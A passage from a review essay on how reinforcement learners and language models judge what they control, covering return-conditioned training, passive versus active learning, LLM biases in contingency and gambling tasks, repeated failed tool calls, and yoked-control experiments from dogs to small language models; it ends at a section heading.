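Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned model can reliably reach a target only if, given the actions taken, knowing that the target was reached gives no further information about the outcomes of chance events. A target payoff of 5 fails this condition because the gamble wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time among plays that paid 5. Using the label "gambled" as the target meets the condition, since plays with that label still win 10% of the time.

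Their fix, ESPER, learns such labels. One network assigns each recorded episode to a group, and another tries to predict the next state using the group label. Training pushes the first network to produce labels that help predict the player's actions but not the environment. The program then calculates each group's average return and trains a policy with that average as the target. In the gamble example, the groups would be "safe", which averages 1, and "gambled", which averages 0.5. An operator who asks for the highest available average gets the safe action.

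ESPER reached the maximum of 1 on the three-action game and .81 on 2048. But it needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, criticized ESPER for handling random changes of state but not random rewards. They also pointed out that two different ways of behaving can have the same average return, and a policy given only the average may mix them. Their method replaces the return given to the policy with a learned summary of what happened later in the episode. Training requires the summary to add no information about any reward or next state beyond what the history and the action already provide. To act, the program draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

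Yang and colleagues prove that their method's average return matches the estimate, assuming that the recordings match the environment and training is free of errors. They also tested the method on a slot machine with two arms. In one version, the better arm paid 90% of the time and the other paid 10%, but the recorded player had pulled the better arm on only 10% of plays. In 1,000 plays, each arm would have about 90 wins, so a return-conditioned model chooses them equally often and wins half the time. Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible win rate of 90%. On a slippery grid where moves often went sideways, it had a clear advantage only when the recorded play was poor.

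### What imitating success can teach

Developers often train language models by collecting the model's own answers, keeping the successful ones and fine-tuning on them. This is also a way of asking which actions accompanied success. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that how much it helps depends on a quantity he calls action-influence:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

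Each action counts toward the standard deviation and the average in proportion to how often the recorded policy chose it. If the policy pressed Lever 1 with probability .5, and the success rate was .9 after a press and .1 otherwise, the standard deviation of the success rates is .4 and their average is .5, so action-influence is (.4/.5)², or .64. Nine-tenths of the successes followed a press, so imitating the successes raises the probability of pressing from .5 to .9. The success rate then rises from .5 to .82, an improvement of 64%.

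For Lever 2, action-influence is zero. Half of the successes followed a press, so a learner that imitates the successes keeps pressing half the time. As with a policy gradient, rewards that don't depend on the action have no average effect, so fine-tuning a language model on answers selected by coin flips should leave its behaviour unchanged on average.

Russo shows that action-influence also equals a measure of how far the policy moves. A trainer could therefore compare the model before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much its choices had mattered, without collecting new results. But a small change doesn't necessarily mean that the choices hadn't mattered, because action-influence is also zero when the recorded policy always did the same thing.

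This result is compatible with the failures above. In Yang and colleagues' slot machine example, the recorded player won 18% of the time, so winning half the time is a large improvement but still far from 90%. Imitating successes helps very little when success rates are close together. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities .495 and .505, and imitating the successes closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

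Russo's guarantee also covers only the chosen definition of success. In the gamble example, if success means a payoff of 5, imitation doubles the probability of success from .05 to .1 but lowers the average payoff from .75 to .5. Russo warns that defining success by a threshold on returns can cause this kind of mismatch.

When a language model only writes text, no chance events intervene between its tokens, because each token is added directly to the text. An agent that uses websites or other software does face chance events, and a model trained to imitate its successful episodes can copy its actions but can't reproduce any chance events that helped them succeed.

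### Actions mistaken for evidence

A recording can mislead a model even when luck plays no part, if the recorded person knew something that the recording doesn't include. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings used to train the model show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding the prize.

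The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the recordings it was trained on, the prize was always in the box that was opened. The model therefore treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, and predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written "do":

P(prize | box 1 opened, in the recordings) = 1

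P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

In the second line, the prize is equally likely to be in either box because a random choice reveals nothing about where it is. The expert's knowledge affects both the action and the result, as the time of day does in the disconnected lever example. Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a target return can cause the same error, because asking for a payoff of 5 is like telling the model that the gamble will win.

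The error can build up over several actions. In another of their examples, one of five arms gives a reward with probability .75 and the others with probability .25. The recorded expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The table shows the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that a model should assign to the arm it has just chosen being the best one.

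| | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After a reward | 82% | 43% |
| After no reward | 33% | 8% |

If the model counts its own choice as evidence, it becomes more confident in an arm even when that arm gives no reward, and this can make it more likely to choose the arm again. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 choices for each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of its 20 choices were rewarded. When it treated its choices as interventions, it mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three runs.

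The same problem arises when a language model continues a conversation that includes its own text. If it learned from text by people who knew what they were talking about, it may treat its own guess as information from such a person. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear. They also warn that retraining models on model-written text would reinforce the models' errors.

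One proposed way to train a model to treat its actions as interventions is to let it act, then have an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what they would have done. Training makes the expert's answer more probable, but the model's own action stays in the history. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after box 2 was opened. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in a different box that time. A model that learns from the results of its own actions also avoids the problem, since its choices can't depend on facts it hasn't seen.

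### Why passive agents fail

Learning from recordings can also fail when nothing is hidden. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played, and both agents learned from its experience in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights. The passive agent did much worse in most games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

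The researchers also trained an agent, copied it and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing while the copy trained on the results. The copy started with the original's skill but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

In the lever example, this can happen if the active agent presses Lever 1 on nearly every trial. Both agents learn that pressing yields .9, but the recordings contain few trials without a press, so the passive agent's network might wrongly estimate that not pressing yields .95. The passive agent then stops pressing, and the recordings rarely correct its estimate. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would try not pressing, usually get nothing and revise its estimate.

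Ostrovski and colleagues' tests support this explanation. Passive agents came closer to the active agents' performance when the active agents took more random actions, which filled gaps in the data. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference. The way networks generalize from limited data also mattered. When a passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only that last layer, it did as well as the active agent.

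Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping, in which an agent uses its own value estimates as training targets, amplifies passive agents' errors but doesn't cause them. Earlier work had often attributed the errors to bootstrapping, but passive agents still failed in most games when they used the active agent's targets, and the problem persisted when training used only the actual returns. The most effective remedy was to let passive agents generate some of their own training data. Generating 10% to 20% of it greatly reduced the performance gap between passive and active agents, and generating half removed the gap.

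Unlike the yoked copies in Schulz's experiment, these passive agents had data that paired every reward with the action that earned it, so the contingencies could be learned. Their failure is mainly evidence of how inaccurate a network's predictions can be for actions that are rare in its training data.

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), passive agents tended to do worse than active ones across 31 robot and game tasks, even though each agent learned to predict what would follow its actions and then practised inside those predictions. The passive agents did worse because they learned to exploit mistakes in the predictions and never found out that the resulting plans didn't work. In a maze, the typical place on the active agent's final route had been visited 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent, which never reached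 the goal.

Recordings of exploration helped, but expert demonstrations alone weren't enough. An otherwise passive agent matched the active agent's performance when it could also gather experience of its own, equal to about 6% of its recorded data.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

A learner could also learn from recordings how to find out what it controls. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. In each recording, an expert spent the first five steps setting each variable in turn and observing the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action given what it had found. The learner trained only by imitating these recordings.

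In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The learner still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched strategies based on correlations or on repeating whatever had worked best so far. It had learned a procedure that could reveal a link it had never seen. Follow-up tests showed that it had to set the variables itself rather than just observe them.

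In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner correctly experimented on combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test.

Ortega and colleagues had concluded that, in general, demonstrations alone can't teach an agent to imitate an expert. The two results are compatible because the experts knew different things. The expert with the boxes knew where the prize was, so its choice revealed the location. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' study began without knowing the causal links and tested the variables in a set order from a random starting point. Only the results of its experiments revealed the links, and the learner could see those results too.

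Recordings of someone who tests each new lever by coin flip could likewise teach a model to test levers it has never seen.

### When recordings are enough

What the recordings must contain depends on what the learner needs from them.

| What the learner needs | What the recordings must provide |
|---|---|
| To repeat actions that earned a high return | A nearly deterministic environment, or a way to separate the choices from chance |
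| To know which action is best | Enough examples of each relevant action in each relevant situation, and a record of any hidden reason that affected both the action and the result |
| To discover what it controls | Examples of experiments by someone without hidden knowledge, and an opportunity to experiment later |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that return-conditioned learning needs stricter conditions than methods that estimate the value of actions. Value-estimating methods can also combine good parts of different recorded episodes.

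Language models may meet the conditions in the last row better than most learners, because their training text includes reports of experiments. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for a reader who didn't run the experiment. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models absorb causal regularities from scientific text without doing experiments, because the people who wrote the text understood those regularities. Scientific text also often gives the reason someone chose an action, and that reason would otherwise be a hidden cause.

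Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to change an object's colour, shape or texture to discover which feature earned a reward, then use that knowledge to choose among new objects. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. The model succeeded when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the two familiar features, and the model chose from a list of actions, so the result shows only what the model can do with a strong prompt.

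Newer language models have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their skill at experimenting can't be explained by recordings alone. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the effects of acting and watching. In it, 102 people freely tested objects on a machine to work out which ones activated it and by what rule, while others saw only the tests a matched explorer had chosen. Six language models, including GPT-5, also explored the machine. A language model that saw another model's tests would have the same evidence without having chosen it, so comparing the two would show whether choosing the tests helps.

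## How language models judge control from evidence in their context

A language model can also judge control without training on the task, by reading a list of actions and outcomes in its prompt. Its weights stay fixed, so its answer depends on the list and on what it learned beforehand. When researchers gave three models lists in which a medicine made no difference, the models usually rated it as at least somewhat effective. Other researchers have found that models often keep going after losing bets and failed commands. It is hard to tell whether any of this comes from a mistaken belief about control.

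### What people make of the same evidence

In the best-known human experiment, published in 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose on each trial whether to press a button, then watch whether a green light came on. In some problems the button had no effect on the light, so ΔP was zero. In those problems, students who weren't depressed claimed little control if the light came on 25% of the time, but much more if it came on 75%. Depressed students gave low ratings in both cases.

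People also rate their control higher when they act more often. Lever 2 lights up 70% of the time whatever anyone does. A person who presses it on 80 of 100 trials sees about 56 presses followed by light, while a person who presses on 20 sees about 14. Matute and colleagues describe both effects in their review. A model that judges control as people do should overrate a useless action most when the action and the outcome are both common.

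### Rating a medicine that makes no difference

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted this kind of task into 1,000 lists of patients. They wrote 100 pairs of a treatment and a condition, using invented names ("Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn"), placeholders like "Medicine Y", alternative medicine, and established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. For each pair, they made ten lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing who took the treatment and who recovered. In every list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment.

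The prompt cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was, from 0 (non-effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). The model had to reply with only a number. Each model rated every list ten times.

| Model | Average rating | Median | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 4.6% |
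| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 20.5% |

The paper also reports a run at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Its averages, medians and standard deviations exactly match those of the main run, which looks like a copying error. A third run, at each model's default temperature, gave similar averages of 75.2, 43.5 and 33.8, so the main result probably doesn't depend on temperature.

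In 2024, Carro and colleagues studied a related error, in which models writing news headlines present a correlation as a cause. Other work from that year found that models did little better than chance at inferring causes from correlations. According to the 2025 paper, no earlier study had given language models the contingency task itself.

### Whether zero is the right answer

Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as some degree of illusion. But they also say the lists contain too little information to establish a causal link. That is a reason to answer "I can't tell", which the prompt didn't offer as an option.

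In the example list in their appendix, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine and 13 of those recovered, while 3 of the other 6 recovered. Both recovery rates are 50%, so ΔP is zero. (Their summary of the list gives different counts, but ΔP is zero there too.) With only six untreated patients, though, the standard error of the difference is √(.5 × .5 × (1/26 + 1/6)), or about .23. A medicine that raised the recovery rate by 30 percentage points could easily produce such a list.

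Suppose a reader assumes that the medicine either helps or does nothing, and initially considers every size of benefit equally likely. After reading this list, the reader's average estimate of the benefit would be about 18 percentage points, or about 8 with 100 patients split evenly between treatment and no treatment. If the scale measures percentage points of benefit, a careful reader could therefore give a rating in the teens, far below GPT-4o-mini's average of 76. The other two models are harder to judge because their median rating was 50, and a model with no way to express doubt might choose the middle of the scale, even though the prompt labels it "quite effective".

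Prior knowledge could also justify a high rating for some treatments. Paracetamol, for example, does reduce fever, and a short list of patients shouldn't outweigh that knowledge. But prior knowledge can't explain the overall result, because the models rated invented and placeholder medicines slightly higher than real ones.

The study's statistical tests add little. They reject the hypothesis that the ratings centre on zero, but ratings can't go below zero, so any error pushes them up. Carro and colleagues mention that models may simply avoid extreme numbers.

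A bigger gap is that every medicine in the study was useless, so a model that gave 75 to everything would look the same as one that rated good medicines above bad ones but rated both too high. The study also doesn't test whether ratings rise with the frequency of treatment or recovery, as they do in people. The order of the patients could matter too, because the example list opens with 13 people in a row who took the medicine and recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest varying the order and including medicines that work or do harm.

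Asking for the two recovery rates separately would also help. A model that reported 50% for both groups but still rated the medicine at 75 would have the right rates but leave one out of its rating, like someone who judges Lever 2 only by what happens when they press it. A model that got the rates wrong would have a counting problem, which a calculator could fix.

### Reasoning step by step and irrelevant text

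The three models had to answer without working through the problem first. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared direct answers with written step-by-step reasoning in more than 20 models, on a different causal task. Some of those models let users set a reasoning budget, but the paper doesn't report results separately for each budget, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes a difference.

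In the task, two independent causes can each produce the same effect, such as a lever and a timer that can each turn on a light. If the light is on and the timer is off, someone probably pressed the lever. Finding that the timer is on makes a press less likely, because the timer already accounts for the light, an inference psychologists call explaining away. A learner needs similar reasoning to work out that Lever 2's light would have come on without a press.

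Each model answered 11 questions of this kind with a probability from 0 to 100, and Dettki and colleagues compared the answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. They measured explaining away as

probability of cause 1 when the effect is present and cause 2 is absent − probability of cause 1 when both the effect and cause 2 are present

This was about .1 for the students, and most models scored much higher. The instructions also said that the two causes were independent. Most models treated them that way when given no information about the effect, while people tended to let one cause influence their estimate of the other.

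Weak explaining away needn't be a mistake, because the task doesn't say how strong the causes are or whether anything else can produce the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and works 80% of the time, and nothing else produces the effect. The correct difference is then .45. If each cause works 60% of the time and unmentioned causes produce the effect 30% of the time, the correct difference is only .15, close to the students' answers. Dettki and colleagues fitted a model of this type to the answers, and people's answers implied a larger role for unmentioned causes than most language models' answers did.

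That difference could matter for judging control. A reader who assumes that nothing else turns on the light will credit the lever with every light that follows a press, unless they learn otherwise from the trials without a press. Dettki and colleagues didn't test this, but this reasoning suggests that a model could do well on their task and still overestimate how well the medicines work in Carro and colleagues' study.

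Dettki and colleagues found that many models became less consistent when a problem included irrelevant text, either filler or sentences from an unrelated topic, such as a remark about interest rates in a problem about the weather. Explaining away became weaker in many models, and more of them let one cause affect their estimate of the other. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every condition, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much steadier when it reasoned first. These results are a good reason to repeat the medicine ratings with reasoning allowed, though the two tasks differ too much to predict the result.

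### Betting on a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) examined how models behave in a game whose outcomes they can't control, rather than how they rate control when asked. The study began with four models, and a later revision added two more.

Each game started with $100. Every bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 cents per dollar bet. After each round, the model could bet again or stop and keep its money. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose the amount, starting from $5. The model could control how much it risked and when it stopped, but not whether a bet won.

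The table shows how often each model lost all its money, based on 1,600 games per figure.

| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Model chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Part of this difference comes from how much a player can lose in each round. A player who can stake everything can go broke in one round, while a player with fixed $10 bets has to lose at least ten times, and GPT-4o-mini stopped after 1.8 rounds on average. In a separate investment game, the share of fixed-bet games that ended in bankruptcy rose from 5.8% to 46.5% as Lee and colleagues raised the limit on each investment from $10 to $70. But when they gave GPT-4o-mini the same maximum bet in both versions of the slot-machine game, choosing the bet still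 raised the bankruptcy rate by 11 to 18 percentage points.

Going broke is also weak evidence of a false belief about control. The 32 versions of the prompt came from adding or leaving out five extra passages, one of which gave the model a goal. In the first version of the paper, the goal was to double the money to $200. Since every bet loses money on average, a player who starts with $100 and keeps going until it has $200 or nothing must go broke at least half the time. It could do so while knowing exactly what the odds were. (The revised paper describes this passage as asking the model to set its own target.)

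The printed prompts leave some doubt about whether the models were given the odds. The basic prompt in the paper's first version includes the win rate and the payout. The one in the revision omits them, but the revision describes its examples as compact versions. The results for the original four models are the same in both versions. If the prompt didn't give the odds, placing a few bets to learn them would be sensible.

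### How the study identified an illusion of control

The first version of the paper attributed extreme bets, defined as at least half the balance, to an illusion of control. It also interpreted individual answers from GPT-4o-mini as evidence of the illusion. One answer was that a win pays three times the bet and could recover some of the losses. That is true, and it doesn't imply that the model thought it could influence the machine.

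The revision searches the models' written reasoning for key phrases. Its examples, such as a model concluding from a few rounds that small bets work better, are closer to what psychologists mean by the term. All six models used such language more often when the prompt included a goal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their keyword rules against human judgement, and that the search measures wording.

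*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* raises the more specific objection that a model is following a suggestion if it searches for a pattern after being told that the machine might have a hidden one. Half of Lee and colleagues' prompts included this hint, and the reasoning they scored as illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts. In the first version of their paper, the hint even ended with an instruction to try to identify the pattern.

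The objection weakens the evidence about beliefs more than the evidence about bankruptcies. According to the revised paper, the hint about patterns raised bankruptcies less than the goal or an instruction to maximize rewards did. Lee and colleagues also measured how often models talked about patterns when the prompt didn't include the hint. When models could choose their bets, this talk rose by 0.8 to 7.9 points in four models but fell by 2.3 points in Gemini and 6.0 in Llama. Llama went broke far more often than any other model, so talk of patterns is a poor explanation for its losses.

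They also found internal features in Llama that differed between games that ended in bankruptcy and games the model stopped. Replacing some of these features with their average values from the stopped games made the model about 29 percentage points more likely to stop. These features therefore influence whether the model keeps betting, but they could represent caution or the size of the balance rather than a belief about control.

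A cleaner test would let the model pay for useless control. For example, it could pay $1 to choose which of two identical machines to play, after reading that both have the same odds. A goal or a taste for risk wouldn't justify paying, so a model that often paid would be acting as if its choice mattered.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Language models operate software by writing short commands called tool calls. If a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and runs the model again. The error is direct evidence that the action didn't work, so the model should become less likely to write the same call again.

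Small models do the opposite and become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan introduced typical mistakes into correct calls, such as a missing argument or a wrongly formatted date, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the prompt showed it failing. Among four candidates (the faulty call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the faulty call's share of the probability rose from .06 to .54 on average. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they never wrote the faulty call before seeing it fail, but they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards. Three of the six models accounted for nearly all of these repeats.

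To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the program had recorded the call. The call still became much more likely, and this increase accounted for 83% of the total effect across his experiments. The main cause was therefore the presence of the call's text in the prompt, since language models tend to copy recent text. The models also responded to the error message itself, but this had a far smaller effect. The message raised the probability of the call slightly further in the office tasks and lowered it slightly when the models repaired faulty Python programs.

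Gumaan also ran a placebo control, because any recorded failure might have made every plausible call more likely. The prompt showed a different wrong call failing, and he measured the probability of the original faulty call, which no longer appeared in the prompt. He reports the results in nats, a unit of log-probability in which an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. For the two models in this control, including the faulty call and its failure in the prompt had raised that call's log-probability by about 19 nats. Its log-probability was 13.7 nats lower in the placebo condition, so most of the effect was specific to the call shown in the prompt. The 13.7 nats is probably an underestimate of this call-specific effect, because the placebo call shared most of its text with the faulty one and some copying therefore remained in the control.

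Telling the models not to repeat failed calls hardly changed these probabilities. Replacing the failed call with a brief note that an attempt had failed removed nearly all the effect. The wording of the note made little difference, which fits the copying explanation.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself. When the prompt included the usual record of failures, 31% of the model's failed calls repeated an earlier failed call. Deleting failures from the prompt raised this to 80%, because the model then saw the same prompt again and always chose its most likely answer. Preventing the model from writing the exact text of a failed call reduced repeats to 8%, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

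These results resemble what we would expect if reward strengthened whatever action came before it, except that here the action became more likely without any reward. They also give reason not to infer a belief in control from persistence. Gumaan's models repeated calls largely because the text was in their context to copy, whereas a person who keeps pressing a dead button may think that it sometimes works.

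The effect may not apply to the much larger models that companies use as agents. Within each model family, the larger version showed a smaller effect. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against treating it as a prediction.

### Whether models are reproducing what they have read

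Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers, gambling manuals and people's accounts of their own superstitions. A model that overrates a useless medicine may therefore be repeating a pattern from its training text without misjudging any evidence. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* develops this objection and audits 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them.

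One way to test a result produced by a prompt is to show the prompt to at least two language models from other developers and ask them to predict how a person would answer after reading it, and how a model would. If the forecasts match the size and direction of the observed change, the experiment can't distinguish a humanlike process from a continuation of familiar text. The process could still be present, since a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts miss a change that appears repeatedly, researchers have a reason to look inside the tested model for the cause.

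The paper applied this to a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and their approximate sizes. But in new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the three models had predicted.

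None of the audited studies of models trained on text used such a forecast or the paper's alternative for changes made by training, which is to describe the training to an untrained copy and see whether it behaves the same way. In 13 of the 43 studies, the study's own data supported some explanation other than a process shared with people. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies separately and agreed on the overall classification of 41, but no human coder has checked their work.

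The objection applies most directly to the medicine ratings. Carro and colleagues' prompt says that the invented medicine can potentially resolve the crisis immediately, then asks to what extent it is effective. In ordinary writing, a high number is a natural continuation. To test the objection, researchers could ask other models to predict a person's rating for the same lists of patients' records, and could also ask for ratings without the lists. A model that gave the same rating with and without the records would not be judging contingency.

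Dettki and colleagues' results count against one simple version of the objection. If models generally reproduced human biases, most should have shown people's weak explaining away, and they didn't. But the training text also includes statistics textbooks, so a model may reproduce a human bias on one task and the textbook answer on another. A general tendency to copy is enough to explain the repeated tool calls, even without any training text about human bias.

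Newer models may do better on all of these tasks. The three models that rated medicines came out in 2024, and those that played slot machines came out in 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which coded the audit, are much more recent. Carro and colleagues published their scenarios and code, so researchers could give the same 1,000 lists to current models, allow step-by-step reasoning, and add some medicines that work.

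## Whether having had control speeds later learning

Two copies of a language model can get the same score on a test and still need very different amounts of training to learn a new task. A model's plasticity is how quickly it learns from further training. One hypothesis is that a model learns faster in later training if its earlier rewards depended on its own answers. Both the hypothesis and the way to test it come from experiments on dogs.

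### Dogs that could not end a shock

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, gave each of 16 dogs 64 electric shocks while a harness held it in place. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight had the same panels, but pressing did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. Another eight dogs received no shocks at this stage.

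A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, some of the lights went out, and a shock began ten seconds later unless the dog had jumped the barrier. Jumping during the shock ended it.

| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks it could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
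| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier argued that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end no matter what they did (a ΔP of zero), and that they then expected the same in the box. This became known as learned helplessness. According to the theory, a helpless animal tries less and is also less plastic, meaning that it learns less when trying works. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier, ended the shock, and then sat through later shocks anyway.

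Earlier control also protected the dogs in a second experiment. Dogs that had first learned to escape in the box later pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did, and still escaped when they returned to the box. Dogs whose first shocks in the box had been inescapable got no such protection. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people also did worse at anagrams and at escaping an unpleasant noise after facing insoluble problems or noise they couldn't stop.

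### What the animals learned

Almost fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded in *Learned helplessness at fifty* that their original theory was backwards. They now think that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

The dogs' scores fit both theories. Lack of control may have harmed the yoked dogs, or the shocks may have harmed both groups until control undid the harm. The evidence for the revised theory comes mainly from rats. *From helplessness to controllability* describes how inescapable shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the brainstem. Activating these neurons with drugs, without any shock, produces the same behaviour as inescapable shock. When a rat can end the shock, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and dampen the neurons' response.

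The original theory requires an animal to detect that a contingency is zero. The revised one requires it to detect only a positive contingency.

Not everyone accepts the revision. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that the evidence for it doesn't rule out learned helplessness. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* describes research suggesting that shocks do harm because they are unpredictable, not because they are uncontrollable. Unpredictability and uncontrollability are hard to separate, because an animal that ends a shock itself also knows when it will end.

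### The trouble with yoking two animals

The psychologist Russell Church pointed out a flaw in yoked experiments in 1964. Suppose half of all animals are sensitive to shock and end it quickly, while the rest end it slowly. Suppose also that only sensitive animals that receive long shocks suffer lasting harm. No animal with control is harmed, because the sensitive ones keep their shocks short. But a quarter of the yoked animals are sensitive and have partners that end the shock slowly, so they are harmed. The yoked group therefore does worse even if control has no effect, and testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias.

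Seligman and Maier's use of average shock durations doesn't solve this problem, because a yoked dog that is sensitive to shock still gets longer shocks than it would if it could end them itself.

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, tested the objection by giving two yoked chicks the same shocks as each chick that had control. If the pattern of shocks caused the harm, the two yoked chicks should have performed similarly. The correlation between their escape times was only .02, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a true correlation of .6. Job also calculated that the bias could affect at most about half of the yoked chicks, yet 16 of the 18 showed the effect, which is better evidence than the correlation.

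Church described a second source of bias, which Job didn't test. An animal's sensitivity can change from moment to moment, and only an animal with control can end a shock sooner when it hurts more. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* avoids comparing individuals by recording when a mouse receives shocks for pressing one lever, then replaying those shocks to the same mouse while it has a different lever. But the mouse may not be equally sensitive both times.

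### Two copies of one language model

Schulz adapted the dog experiment for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with rewards in place of shocks. The experiment compared copies of the model that were identical at the start, so differences between individuals couldn't bias the comparison.

In the first experiment, the model played a text game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair earned a reward with probability .9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability .1 otherwise. The other copy, yoked to the first, received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also received a penalty of 0.2 whenever they answered B first, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

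Supervised training had already taught the starting model to answer BA, the rewarded sequence, in this game. The model had also learned to answer AB in a second game, which every copy kept practising throughout the experiment. Each copy then trained for 64 updates, with eight plays of the first game per update.

Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. The cost, but not the rewards, gave the yoked copies a reason to prefer one answer over another, and they answered AA in 2,369 plays.

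Schulz then kept only each copy's weights. Each copy learned a new version of the game, with the letters X and Y, four times, once for each possible sequence. Schulz measured learning by averaging a copy's expected net reward (reward minus costs) at six times during 32 updates, then subtracting its starting value. The copies that had had control gained 4.02 points more than their twins, where a point is .01 of expected net reward, and the difference was positive in all eight pairs.

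The advantage was largest (5.39 points) when the target matched the old rewarded sequence, and practice could explain it there. But the copies with control also learned faster on the two targets that repeated a single letter. They started 2.36 and 0.88 points of probability behind their twins on these targets, and after four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead. By 16 updates, both kinds of copy had reached about the same level.

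The result held when Schulz trained eight new starting models and ran three pairs from each, and the advantage averaged 3.02 points. The advantage was 3.90 points with four starting versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which is about three times the size. It was only 0.61 points for the reverse of the rewarded sequence, and the confidence interval included zero. Every copy had been practising that pattern in the second game, so there may have been little left to learn.

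### Help from control or harm from its absence

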